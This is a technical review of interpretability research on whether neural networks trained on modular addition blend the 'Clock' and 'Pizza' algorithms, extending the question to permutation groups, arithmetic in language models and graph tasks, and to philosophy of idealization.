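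Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a method called persistent homology to count holes in the cloud of points for 100 networks of each kind, with one to three layers. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed cavity. In the first layer, added networks and both transformers mostly formed discs, while concatenated networks formed tori. From the second layer on, the added networks and the transformers formed discs or circles, with fewer discs under learned attention, and the concatenated networks formed circles.

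In the logits, one frequency's contribution places each input pair at the angle w(a+b), at a distance from the center equal to the envelope. A Clock therefore forms a thin ring, a Pizza fills the disc almost completely, and a blend forms a ring whose hole has a radius equal to the envelope's lowest value.

Small holes are hard to detect with persistent homology. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the discs they found in the logits to this problem, after checking some by hand. The hole counts therefore can't distinguish a pure Pizza from a blend that is mostly Pizza. The smaller number of discs under learned attention is consistent with slightly flatter envelopes, but it doesn't measure how much flatter they are.

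### Does the Clock occur in practice?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is plausible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They argue that a group of simple neurons can form only a disc or a torus, and that first-layer neurons in trained networks are simple.

The first part is true almost by definition, because the Clock's representation consists of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which are second-order waves, and simple neurons contain none. The conclusion therefore depends on whether real first-layer neurons contain second-order waves, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some do when attention is learned. Two attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' network also supplied products of this kind.

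The 703-network study doesn't settle the matter, because it infers phases from peaks by assuming simple neurons. A neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal with or without a second-order wave that reaches its maximum at the same input pair. The off-diagonal spread under learned attention shows that the neurons' phases match less closely, but it does not measure multiplication.

The principal components are better evidence, since a large second-order wave would need extra dimensions. But small waves can affect the logits much more than their share of the variance suggests. Using the same approximations as before, suppose that 1% of a group's input variance lies outside the Pizza's disc. The envelope for opposite inputs, as a share of its value for equal inputs, would then be about

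- 9% if the variance comes from phase differences
- 14% if it comes from second-order waves
- 32% if it comes from first-order waves at twice the frequency

A real example is the Pizza network of Yip and colleagues, in which waves at double the frequency made the logits resemble a Clock's. By the calculation above, those waves would need to account for only about 2.4% of the input variance to produce the 98% fit to the Clock's formula. This is consistent with the finding that, in most cases, each neuron's main frequency explained over 96% of its input variance.

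But none of these effects would turn Model B's disc into a Clock. Zhong and colleagues found that its accuracy did not vary with a−b when they isolated its circles, which suggests a nearly flat envelope. The two results are hard to reconcile if the output weights are those of simple neurons. Frequency 21, the only one Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted for this network, may not be typical. The output weights could also amplify the waves outside the disc, or isolating a circle could change how the attention layer behaves. Extracting the envelope at frequency 21 from Model B's full logits would show whether the results really conflict.

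A pure Clock in the first layer therefore appears to be rare or absent in these networks, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim. Learned attention may still multiply, and that multiplication may still affect the logits. A researcher could measure its contribution by fitting every first-layer neuron with waves in a, b, 2a, 2b and a+b, each with its own size and phase. In a network from the middle of the attention-rate sweep, those sizes and phases would show how much of any intermediate envelope comes from multiplication, how much from mismatched phases and how much from the doubled-frequency correction.

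## Whether the two algorithms are distinct enough to blend

A network can blend the Clock and the Pizza only if they are different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues treat them as different. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks carry out a single algorithm in various ways. On that view, a network halfway between the Clock and the Pizza is another version of the same algorithm.

The disagreement is part of a wider one about universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis is true, findings about one network carry over to others. The Clock and Pizza algorithms seemed to be evidence against it, because Zhong and colleagues found both in networks that had learned the same task.

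### The argument for a single algorithm

McCracken and colleagues start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one modular sum into several smaller ones. It applies when p is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. For 2 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, adding modulo 3 gives 1 and adding modulo 4 gives 3. The numbers on the clock that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Only 7 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

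Circles can do the same job. At frequency 4, each hour is 120° past the last, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 land on the same point. At frequency 3, each hour is 90° past the last, so 3, 7 and 11 land on the same point. If a network adds the Clock's logits from these two circles, 7 gets a total of 2 and the next highest, 4 and 10, get 1. With frequency 1 alone, 7 would lead by only 0.134.

When p is a prime such as 59, no two numbers share a point on any circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbors on the circle. At frequency 17, neighbors differ by 7, so one approximate coset around 0 is 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. A wave at frequency 17 takes similar values at all five numbers.

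They call the resulting algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It has three steps:

1. Choose roughly log p frequencies at random.
2. At each frequency, use neurons with different phases to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer.
3. Add the neurons' contributions, so that the candidate favored at every frequency gets the highest logit.

The Clock and the Pizza would then be two ways to carry out the second step. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs for breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting a starting point's neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on. One program may use a linked list and the other a queue, so their compiled code can differ a lot even though both perform breadth-first search.

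### Why about log p frequencies are enough

A wrong candidate can rival the right one only if the two are close together at every frequency. Each additional random frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor. There are p − 1 wrong candidates to rule out, so the number of frequencies needs to grow only as fast as log p.

McCracken and colleagues turn this into an estimate for m frequencies of equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other candidate by more than δm if

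m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = ½ and δ = 0.156, the formula simplifies to m > ln p, so it requires five frequencies for p = 59 or p = 113. The main network of Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113, used five. But the match depends on the choice of δ. With δ = 0.3, the formula requires seven frequencies for p = 59.

The logarithmic growth is a better test. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with p up to 4,013 and attention-free networks with p up to 4,999. In every architecture, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

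This result should hold for both the Clock and the Pizza, so it does not show that they are the same. The estimate assumes the Clock's constant envelope. For the Pizza, one would have to check every wrong candidate at every value of a−b, which makes about p² cases instead of p. Since log p² is 2 log p, the growth would still be logarithmic.

Two other findings support the single-algorithm view more directly. In 5,000 networks trained with p = 66, all architectures favored frequencies that produce exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to learn the exact theorem, but many learned only one such frequency, which can't determine the answer by itself. They also found that the Lissajous curves in non-circular embeddings appeared whenever a plot combined two principal components with different frequencies. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside may therefore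 use the same waves as the rest.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets also explain networks trained on other group operations, such as combining permutations, where Stander and colleagues had found exact cosets. They have not tested the groups between these two cases.

### What the template leaves out

The definition of an approximate coset is very loose because the run of neighbors can have any length, up to the whole circle. A wave is always positive along one continuous arc, so every sinusoidal neuron qualifies. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this in the proof of their main theorem and say that the real evidence is their finding that neurons are sinusoidal. The claim that neurons are sinusoidal is testable, but it is about the shape of the neurons' inputs, which doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza because both can be built from waves.

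The comparison with the exact theorem is also weaker than it looks. In the exact version that McCracken and colleagues construct, each neuron has a bias that keeps it off unless the answer is in its coset. An ordinary simple neuron has no such guarantee. Suppose a neuron on the 12-hour face has two waves that both peak at 0, so its output weight is highest for the answer 0. For the inputs 2 and 2, each wave is at half its maximum and the neuron is active. The correct answer is 4, but the neuron's output weight for 4 is −0.5, so it lowers the right answer's score. The network gets the sum right only because other neurons outweigh this one, so it is adding up graded evidence rather than intersecting lists as the exact theorem does.

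McCracken and colleagues describe the shared solution as "computational-level", a term from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished what problem a system solves (the computational level) from how it solves it (the algorithmic level) and what physically carries it out. If the approximate theorem belongs to the computational level, two networks could share it and still use different algorithms. But McCracken and colleagues also call it an abstract algorithm and a strategy, which suggests the algorithmic level.

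A similar problem affects the geometric argument of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. They hypothesize that all the architectures compute the same map, from the pair of input positions to the position at angle w(a+b), through different intermediate shapes. But this map is modular addition represented on circles. Any network that solves the task with circular embeddings and a circular output has to approximate it, so the intermediate shapes are where algorithms could differ.

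The differences can also affect the answers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza network failed at particular values of a−b and the Clock network did not. In the 12-hour example, the plain Pizza has the same problem even with both circles. For 1 + 7, the Clock gives 8 the highest logit. The plain Pizza works at frequency 4, where 1 and 7 coincide, but its logits at frequency 3 are all zero because the two numbers are opposite each other. As a result, 2, 5, 8 and 11 tie for the highest logit.

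The two breadth-first programs never differ in this way, because they visit points in the same order. A closer comparison might be a program that replaces the queue with a stack, so it explores the most recently found point first. The code hardly changes, but programmers call the result depth-first search and consider it a different algorithm.

### Three places to attach the label

Part of the disagreement comes from using the names "Clock" and "Pizza" for different things. Either name can refer to the logit formula, the representation after attention (the midpoint or the angle sum), or the operation that neurons perform.

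Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two algorithms in more than one way. In their main text, the key difference is the nonlinear operation. In an appendix, they define the Pizza by its output pattern rather than its circuit, because many circuits that treat the two inputs alike could produce that pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mostly compare the representations that reach the neurons.

For Model B, the reference Clock of Zhong and colleagues, the three labels disagree:

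- **Logits:** Clock, judging by its high distance irrelevance and its results after circle isolation, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from its neurons that the logits must depend on a−b to some extent.
- **Representation after attention:** Pizza, because the neurons' inputs at frequency 21 form a disc.
- **Operation:** Mixed, because most first-layer neurons only add waves but a few also receive a product from the attention layer.

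The table compares Model B with the reference Pizza and with an attention-free network that concatenates its embeddings.

| Label attached to | Model A (uniform attention) | Model B (learned attention) | Concatenated embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit formula | Pizza | Clock | Close to Clock |
| Representation the neurons receive | Pizza (disc) | Pizza (disc) | Neither (torus) |
| Operation | Pizza | Mostly Pizza, some Clock | Neither: adds waves with unmatched phases |

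Only Model A gets the same label in every row. Model B counts as a blend if the label refers to operations, but not if it refers to logits or to representations alone. Anyone who claims that a network blends the two algorithms therefore has to specify which level they mean.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write in their workshop paper that the Clock and the Pizza are "not distinct", but they also report parts of both in each transformer design. These statements are compatible if the first is about the overall strategy and the second is about its parts. A network could still blend the parts if they are different enough to have separate names.

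### When two algorithms are the same

Computer scientists debated what makes two algorithms the same long before anyone asked this about neural networks. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006), Noson Yanofsky proposed that an algorithm is a class of programs that are essentially the same. He described two extremes, one where every program is its own algorithm and another where all programs that compute the same function share an algorithm.

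Neither extreme allows for blends. Under the first, each trained network has a unique algorithm, so there are no shared algorithms to blend. Under the second, every network that adds correctly has the same algorithm, even one that has memorized the table. Describing a network as a blend requires a standard between the two, and Yanofsky considered the choice subjective. His later *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) again treats algorithms as a level between programs and functions.

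Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise standard can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is the Euclidean algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a name people use for three versions with different intermediate steps. For 48 and 18, the usual version divides repeatedly and gets remainders of 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. A third version uses the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this version reaches 6 without producing 12.

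By that standard, the Clock and the Pizza could also count as the same algorithm, since both start with points on a circle and end with a wave in a+b−c. But Blass and colleagues also argue that the right standard depends on its purpose. A programmer with little memory available may need to distinguish two programs that a mathematician would treat as one. Similarly, someone can treat the Clock and the Pizza as the same algorithm when predicting how many frequencies a network will learn, but not when predicting which sums will fail after damage to one circle.

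Their most relevant examples are chains of small changes. One can sort a pile of exam papers by splitting it into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the sorted stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds the whole pile. Changing the stack size from three papers to four hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Being "the same algorithm" therefore may not be transitive, meaning that A can be the same as B, and B the same as C, without A being the same as C.

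The phases of simple neurons form a similar chain. If a group's phases for a and b can differ by up to 20°, raising that limit to 21° changes almost nothing, but raising it all the way to 180° turns a Pizza that can't add 1 and 7 into a network with the Clock's logits. This continuous path suggests that any boundary between the Clock and the Pizza, such as a cut-off for distance irrelevance, is partly a matter of convention. It doesn't make them one algorithm, just as the exam papers don't make mergesort and insertion sort one.

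A blend does not need a sharp boundary. Blass and colleagues mention a sorting method that does half its work by insertion and half by merging, and an observer could label each step as one or the other. A frequency split would be a blend in this sense, because a researcher could label each circle Clock or Pizza. A group of neurons with loosely matched phases has no separate Clock and Pizza parts to label, so calling it a blend only describes where it lies between two reference points.

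### A test that compares trained networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if the networks that implement them are equivalent. The test repeats the following steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behavior.
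2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal activity into another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, near 1. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

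Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, a task with known algorithms. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The test therefore measures degrees of similarity, which suits the dispute about how similar the Clock and the Pizza are.

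The result still depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. Sun and Toneva point out that an interpretation with no information about the internal computation fits every network that produces the right outputs. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more specific, but it still doesn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

Sun and Toneva do not report trying their test on modular addition, and applying it there would take some care. Two implementations of Pizza at different frequencies could score close to 0, because no linear transformation turns a wave at frequency 17 into one at frequency 3. Altering unimportant components would not help, because it would not change a network's frequencies. Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing one frequency group at a time, after relabeling the numbers so that both groups have frequency 1.

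Researchers could compare a suspected blend with a known Clock and a known Pizza. Moderate scores against both would not confirm that it is a blend, since the sorting solutions also had moderate scores with one another, though none was a mixture of the others.

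## Blending on other tasks

Researchers have also described networks trained on other tasks as combining several algorithms. In some of these networks, the parts compute different results, and the network needs all of them. This is a division of labor rather than a blend, in which the parts compute the same result by different methods. A network with a Clock at frequency 17 and a Pizza at frequency 3 would be a blend, because either circle alone would be enough to identify the sum in exact arithmetic.

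The four kinds of blend also apply to tasks without frequencies. A frequency split becomes a split between whatever parallel parts the network has, and an intermediate envelope becomes any single part whose mechanism lies between two named mechanisms.

### Composing permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, and composing two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. Five items have 120 rearrangements, so a network that learns to compose them must produce the correct result for 14,400 pairs. The order of the two inputs matters, unlike in addition.

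Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with 128 ReLU neurons on this task. They proposed that the networks use matrices:

1. Look up a matrix for each input.
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and add up the diagonal entries. The correct candidate gets the highest total.

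Several families of matrices can represent the permutations, and mathematicians call the basic ones irreducible representations. The "sign" representation has a single entry, which is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the proposal generalizes the Clock.

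In the main network, the sign and standard totals explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the standard representation's product from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (4.79). The network learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard one after about 50,000. It kept the first when it added the second, so it did not switch algorithms.

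Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron responds to cosets, which here are sets such as all the permutations that move item 1 to place 5. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to its coset. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it only means multiplying +1s and −1s.

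They tested this account by altering 128 trained networks:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

Stander and colleagues point to the last row in particular, because the matrix account gives no reason for the loss to fall.

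### Two descriptions of one mechanism

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both groups had missed. In the standard representation, this structure reduces to a simple comparison.

Each of the five places has a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The network has to apply permutation y first and then x. It has 25 neurons, one for each pair of an item j and a final place i. The neuron's input is the number of the place whose contents x moves to i, minus the number of the place to which y moves j. If these are the same place, the combined permutation moves j to i, and the input is zero. An active neuron lowers the logit of every candidate permutation that moves j to i, relative to the other candidates.

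Apart from a constant that all candidates share, the logit of candidate c is therefore

logit(c) = −Σ ReLU(d_j)

The sum runs over the five items, and d_j is the input to the neuron for the pair formed by item j and the place where c puts it. For the correct answer, every d_j is zero. For a wrong answer, some d_j are nonzero but they still sum to zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the logit. The correct answer therefore always has the highest logit, and the network finds it without multiplying two matrices.

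This mechanism also explains the absolute-value result. Since the differences add up to zero, their absolute values add up to exactly twice the ReLU total. Switching from ReLU to absolute value therefore doubles every margin, which roughly squares a small loss. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured loss was even lower.

Chughtai and colleagues correctly observed that the weights of these neurons are combinations of entries from one representation's matrices, and Stander and colleagues correctly observed that the weights are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that, for one input to one neuron, these two observations together are equivalent to Wu and colleagues' own description. McCracken and colleagues wrote that the coset result refuted the claim that networks use the matrix algorithm for every group. This is a fair criticism of the claim that networks multiply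 the matrices, but not of the finding that the weights are built from representations.

Researchers could not have settled the dispute from the logits alone. With the five equally spaced numbers above, the matrix account's totals explain only 53% of the variation in the logits. But if a network has many sets of 25 neurons, each with its own random numbers, the average logit depends only on how many items a candidate misplaces, and the matrix account fits perfectly. Similarly, spreading the phases of simple neurons makes the Clock's formula fit in modular addition.

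Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others of the same size. Chughtai and colleagues found that, of the two representations that use 4 × 4 matrices, networks learned the standard one much more often. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

These networks are not blends under any of the four definitions. Each representation has its own group of neurons, but the groups don't use alternative algorithms. The sign circuit does the same kind of comparison with less computation, and it only determines whether the answer is even or odd.

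### How much of the account is verified

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. For each explanation, they wrote a program that builds an idealized network and calculates a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. A good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to check every input.

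They used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. With the coset explanation, the minimum was 0% for every network. With their own, it averaged 50.4% and was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Calculating the minimum from their explanation took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

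The 0% result doesn't prove the coset explanation false, since the program had to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open. But the earlier interventions are also weaker evidence than they seemed, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that cannot fit the explanation and got results in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues' explanation fails for about half the networks. In many of these, the neurons do not share one set of numbers, or some of the 25 combinations are missing. They suggest that the networks with missing combinations approximate the full sum, much as neurons in modular addition approximate an integral. If a blend exists on this task, it is most likely in these networks, but nobody has identified a second algorithm in them.

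*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* later supported part of the unified account with a proof. The proof covers every finite group, for networks that use squaring instead of ReLU and start with small outputs. It shows that training almost surely drives each neuron to a single representation, and that the neuron's coefficients reduce to a product of two vectors. Wu and colleagues' neurons have this form too. But the proof does not restrict the vectors to the small, finite sets that produce cosets, so it doesn't explain why cosets appear.

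### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text. Several studies have found that they represent numbers on circles, as small networks do, although ordinary addition has no fixed modulus p. The circles have periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 7 and 17 share a point.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three language models use the Clock. The paper describes each number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for the number's size. In the model it examines most closely, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a+b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This helix has nine parameters, yet it fits the activity in some layers better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

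The fit is good evidence that the models compute a+b in this form. But the Pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a+b, so the fit doesn't show that they use the Clock algorithm.

Other work describes networks that split a task into parts. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some circular features track the rough size of a sum and others track its remainder. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes parallel paths in a Claude model, one for the approximate answer and one for the last digit. If one path puts 36 + 59 in the nineties and the other gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. Neither path could produce this answer alone, so they are not two algorithms for the same task.

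In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced such a division to individual neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it to add numbers up to 100 and to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of 12 and could have added directly on that circle.

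To show this, researchers copied part of the model's internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February. Conversely, activity from the August question made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. When the model got a month wrong, the copied activity still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, which means that in these errors the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month.

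This is a division of labor in sequence, because addition and conversion are different subtasks. It resembles a layer split because one operation comes before the other.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 do much of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this type in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes such a circuit as a set of parallel computations that are ambiguous alone but give a clear answer together.

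For 18 + 4, the period-5 cluster cannot distinguish 22 from 27 even if it works perfectly, while a circle with period 100 can in principle distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99. But 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice, whereas they are opposite each other on the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two period-2 neurons, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers. The clusters' information partly overlaps, but each cluster separates some numbers more precisely than the others do.

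A true blend could still exist within a cluster. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one through a smooth version of ReLU. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the first number, a, and another that depends on the second, b. These neurons can then multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, as the Clock requires. In the remaining neurons, both sums depend on both numbers. If the two sums are similar, multiplying them roughly squares a single sum, which is closer to the Pizza. In plain addition, both sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

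If one cluster contains both Pizzas and Clocks, it may compute the same remainder in two ways. Plotting each type's contribution against a−b would test this. At period 10, a Pizza's contribution should fall to zero when a and b differ by 5, while a Clock's should not.

These findings may not apply to other language models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the models it covers have periodic features, but that how usable they are depends on the data, the architecture, how the model splits text into pieces and the training method. Two models can therefore both have circles and still compute sums differently.

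### One graph algorithm for two tasks

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a network with two tasks that seemed to need two algorithms. The inputs were graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges of various lengths. For each point, the network had to output the shortest distance from a starting point and whether the point could be reached from there.

Each task has a classical algorithm. Bellman-Ford finds distances by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbor is shorter than the best one so far. Breadth-first search finds reachable points by spreading outward from the start, ignoring edge lengths. The network had two layers, enough for two steps of either algorithm, and its training penalized unnecessary connections.

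To find the important connections, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to the change in output when they corrupted the inputs. They then built a circuit from complete paths through the highest-scoring connections. This circuit contained 11 of the network's 18,432 connections.

| Version | Distance error | Reachability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0519 | 100% |
| The 11 connections alone | 0.0499 | 98.31% |
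| Everything except the 11 connections | 58,038 | 81.98% |

The last accuracy is what the network would get by calling every point reachable. These results show that both tasks depend on the circuit, but they would also fit two algorithms that share some connections. The weights settle the question. The network's score for reachability is

score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × D

where D is the activity of a neuron that represents the shortest distance. The score is positive, meaning "reachable", when D is below about 9.04. Points that the network hasn't reached keep a starting distance of 1,000, so their scores are far below zero. The network runs Bellman-Ford and checks whether the distance is small. Four more networks with different starting weights learned the same shortcut.

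Here one algorithm serves two tasks, which is almost the reverse of a blend. Unlike breadth-first search, this algorithm would fail on graphs with long enough edges. Lengthening the edges raises D without changing which points are reachable, so the network would eventually label reachable points unreachable. The test graphs did not trigger this mistake, so the network could score 100% with the wrong algorithm.

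A network trained only on distances showed no switch between algorithms either. Its circuit shrank from 73 connections after 1,000 passes through the data to 31 after 2,000 and 10 after 3,000, while its error barely changed. The researchers concluded that the early circuit already worked and that training simplified it.

He, Jenne and colleagues also trained one network on seven graph tasks. The circuits for Bellman-Ford and two other tasks that use edge lengths overlapped substantially, as did those for depth-first search and two related tasks. The overlap shows that the network reuses connections, but these connections could carry out a common subtask, a shortcut like the one above or parts of several algorithms. Distinguishing these possibilities requires working out what the connections compute, as the researchers did for the reachability score.

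## Whether a catalog of algorithms idealizes or misdescribes networks

No trained network follows the Clock's or the Pizza's formula exactly. A catalog entry may be a deliberate simplification, a typical example of a loosely defined group, a mechanism that could solve the task but that the network doesn't use, or a name for one end of a continuous range. Which interpretation a researcher chooses affects what they should report about a blended network.

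### Entries as idealizations

An idealization is an assumption that scientists know to be false but use anyway, such as a frictionless surface. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations by purpose:

- Galilean idealization simplifies a problem to make it solvable, with the intention of restoring the missing details later.
- Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon.
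- Multiple-models idealization keeps several incompatible models of one system, each useful for a different purpose.

The plain Pizza algorithm works well as a Galilean idealization. It ignores the neurons' biases, and adding biases of a plausible size could account for its mismatch with Model A, the reference Pizza network. The catalog's original entry was incomplete but a good place to start.

The Clock can be a minimalist idealization even of a Pizza network, because the envelope only scales the logits up or down. A researcher could reasonably use the Clock entry to explain why the network answers correctly, but would need the Pizza entry, which includes the envelope, to predict which sums will fail after damage to a circle.

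Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), defending falsehoods that scientists never plan to remove. She argues that science aims at understanding, which a false assumption can aid by making a causal pattern stand out from the surrounding detail. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of their own field. They want a theory that gives up detail for insight, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They also want its limits made explicit, and they expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Networks trained on modular addition could easily be among these cases.

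Whether a falsehood is harmless depends on the claim it supports. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain modular addition through the Clock alone, as an example of a network replacing memorized facts with a general principle. That argument would still hold if the network used the Pizza, which also works for pairs outside the training data. But they also credit the circuit with relying on true trigonometric identities. A small Pizza relies on |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is only approximately true, so this part of the argument does depend on which algorithm the network uses.

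### Entries as kinds with fuzzy edges

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds, such as biological species, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a member can lack a few, and borderline cases are normal.

In networks that add the two embeddings, the Pizza fits this description. The neurons' phases match, their activity forms a disc, the gradients for the two inputs are identical, and the envelope usually falls for opposite inputs. These properties occur together because the network adds the embeddings before any neuron acts on them. Learned attention removes this constraint, so a network can have some of the properties without the others. Model B, the reference Clock, has a Pizza's disc at the one frequency examined, but its logits look like a Clock's.

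The Clock is less unified. A network can get a flat envelope by multiplying in its attention layer or by using neurons with unrelated phases. Carl Craver's *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) examines the idea that scientists should split a kind when different mechanisms produce its properties. By that rule, "Clock" covers at least two kinds when it is used as a label for logits.

Craver also argues that researchers can't settle such questions by looking at mechanisms alone, because how closely to compare mechanisms depends partly on what the researchers want to explain. This fairly describes the disagreement between Zhong and colleagues, who compare operations, and McCracken and colleagues, who compare overall strategies.

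In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat "computational model" as a concept without sharp boundaries, which people learn from typical examples such as Turing machines and Python programs. They also point out that algorithms come at different levels of detail. For example, stochastic gradient descent is a general method for training networks, Adam is a more specific version, and a working implementation of Adam must also set a learning rate.

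They do insist that a computational model must predict what would happen if someone changed one of its parts. A catalog entry that consists only of a logit formula doesn't meet this condition, because it has no intermediate parts to change. The Pizza entry meets it only if it includes the midpoint and the absolute values as well as the envelope.

### Entries as possible explanations

In 1957, the philosopher William Dray described "how-possibly" explanations, which show how something could have happened without showing that it did happen that way. Craver and others later drew the same distinction for mechanisms. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do.

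An eight-neuron Pizza built by hand is a how-possibly explanation, which shows one way a network could do the task. A how-actually explanation shows how a particular trained network does it. Zhong and colleagues supplied much of the evidence needed for a how-actually explanation of Model A, including nearly identical gradients, close fits to the isolated logits and failures at the expected values of a−b.

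The difference is easy to see for networks without circles, which have no established algorithm. In one such network, the main component of the embeddings formed a line once Zhong and colleagues rearranged the numbers. Such a network could add two hours by placing the hours 0 to 11 at equal distances along a line and taking the midpoint of the two. For example, 2 and 5 have the midpoint 3.5, while 9 and 10 have the midpoint 9.5, and both pairs have the answer 7. Each answer has at most two possible midpoints, 6 apart, so the network could learn to give that answer a high logit at both.

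With p = 59, there are only 117 possible sums before taking remainders. A ReLU layer needs roughly one neuron per sum to give each sum its own logits, so 512 neurons are more than enough. This proves that the algorithm is possible, but it isn't evidence that any trained network uses it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that language models add with the Clock algorithm. This claim lies between these two cases, because their evidence fits the Pizza algorithm equally well.

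### Names for regions of a continuum

Another view is that continuous quantities are the real description of a network, and the algorithms' names only label regions of their values, much as "warm" and "cold" label ranges of temperature. These quantities include the amplitude and envelope at each frequency, the spread of phases among the neurons, and the strength of a correction at double the frequency. "Pizza" is then the region where the phases match and the correction is weak.

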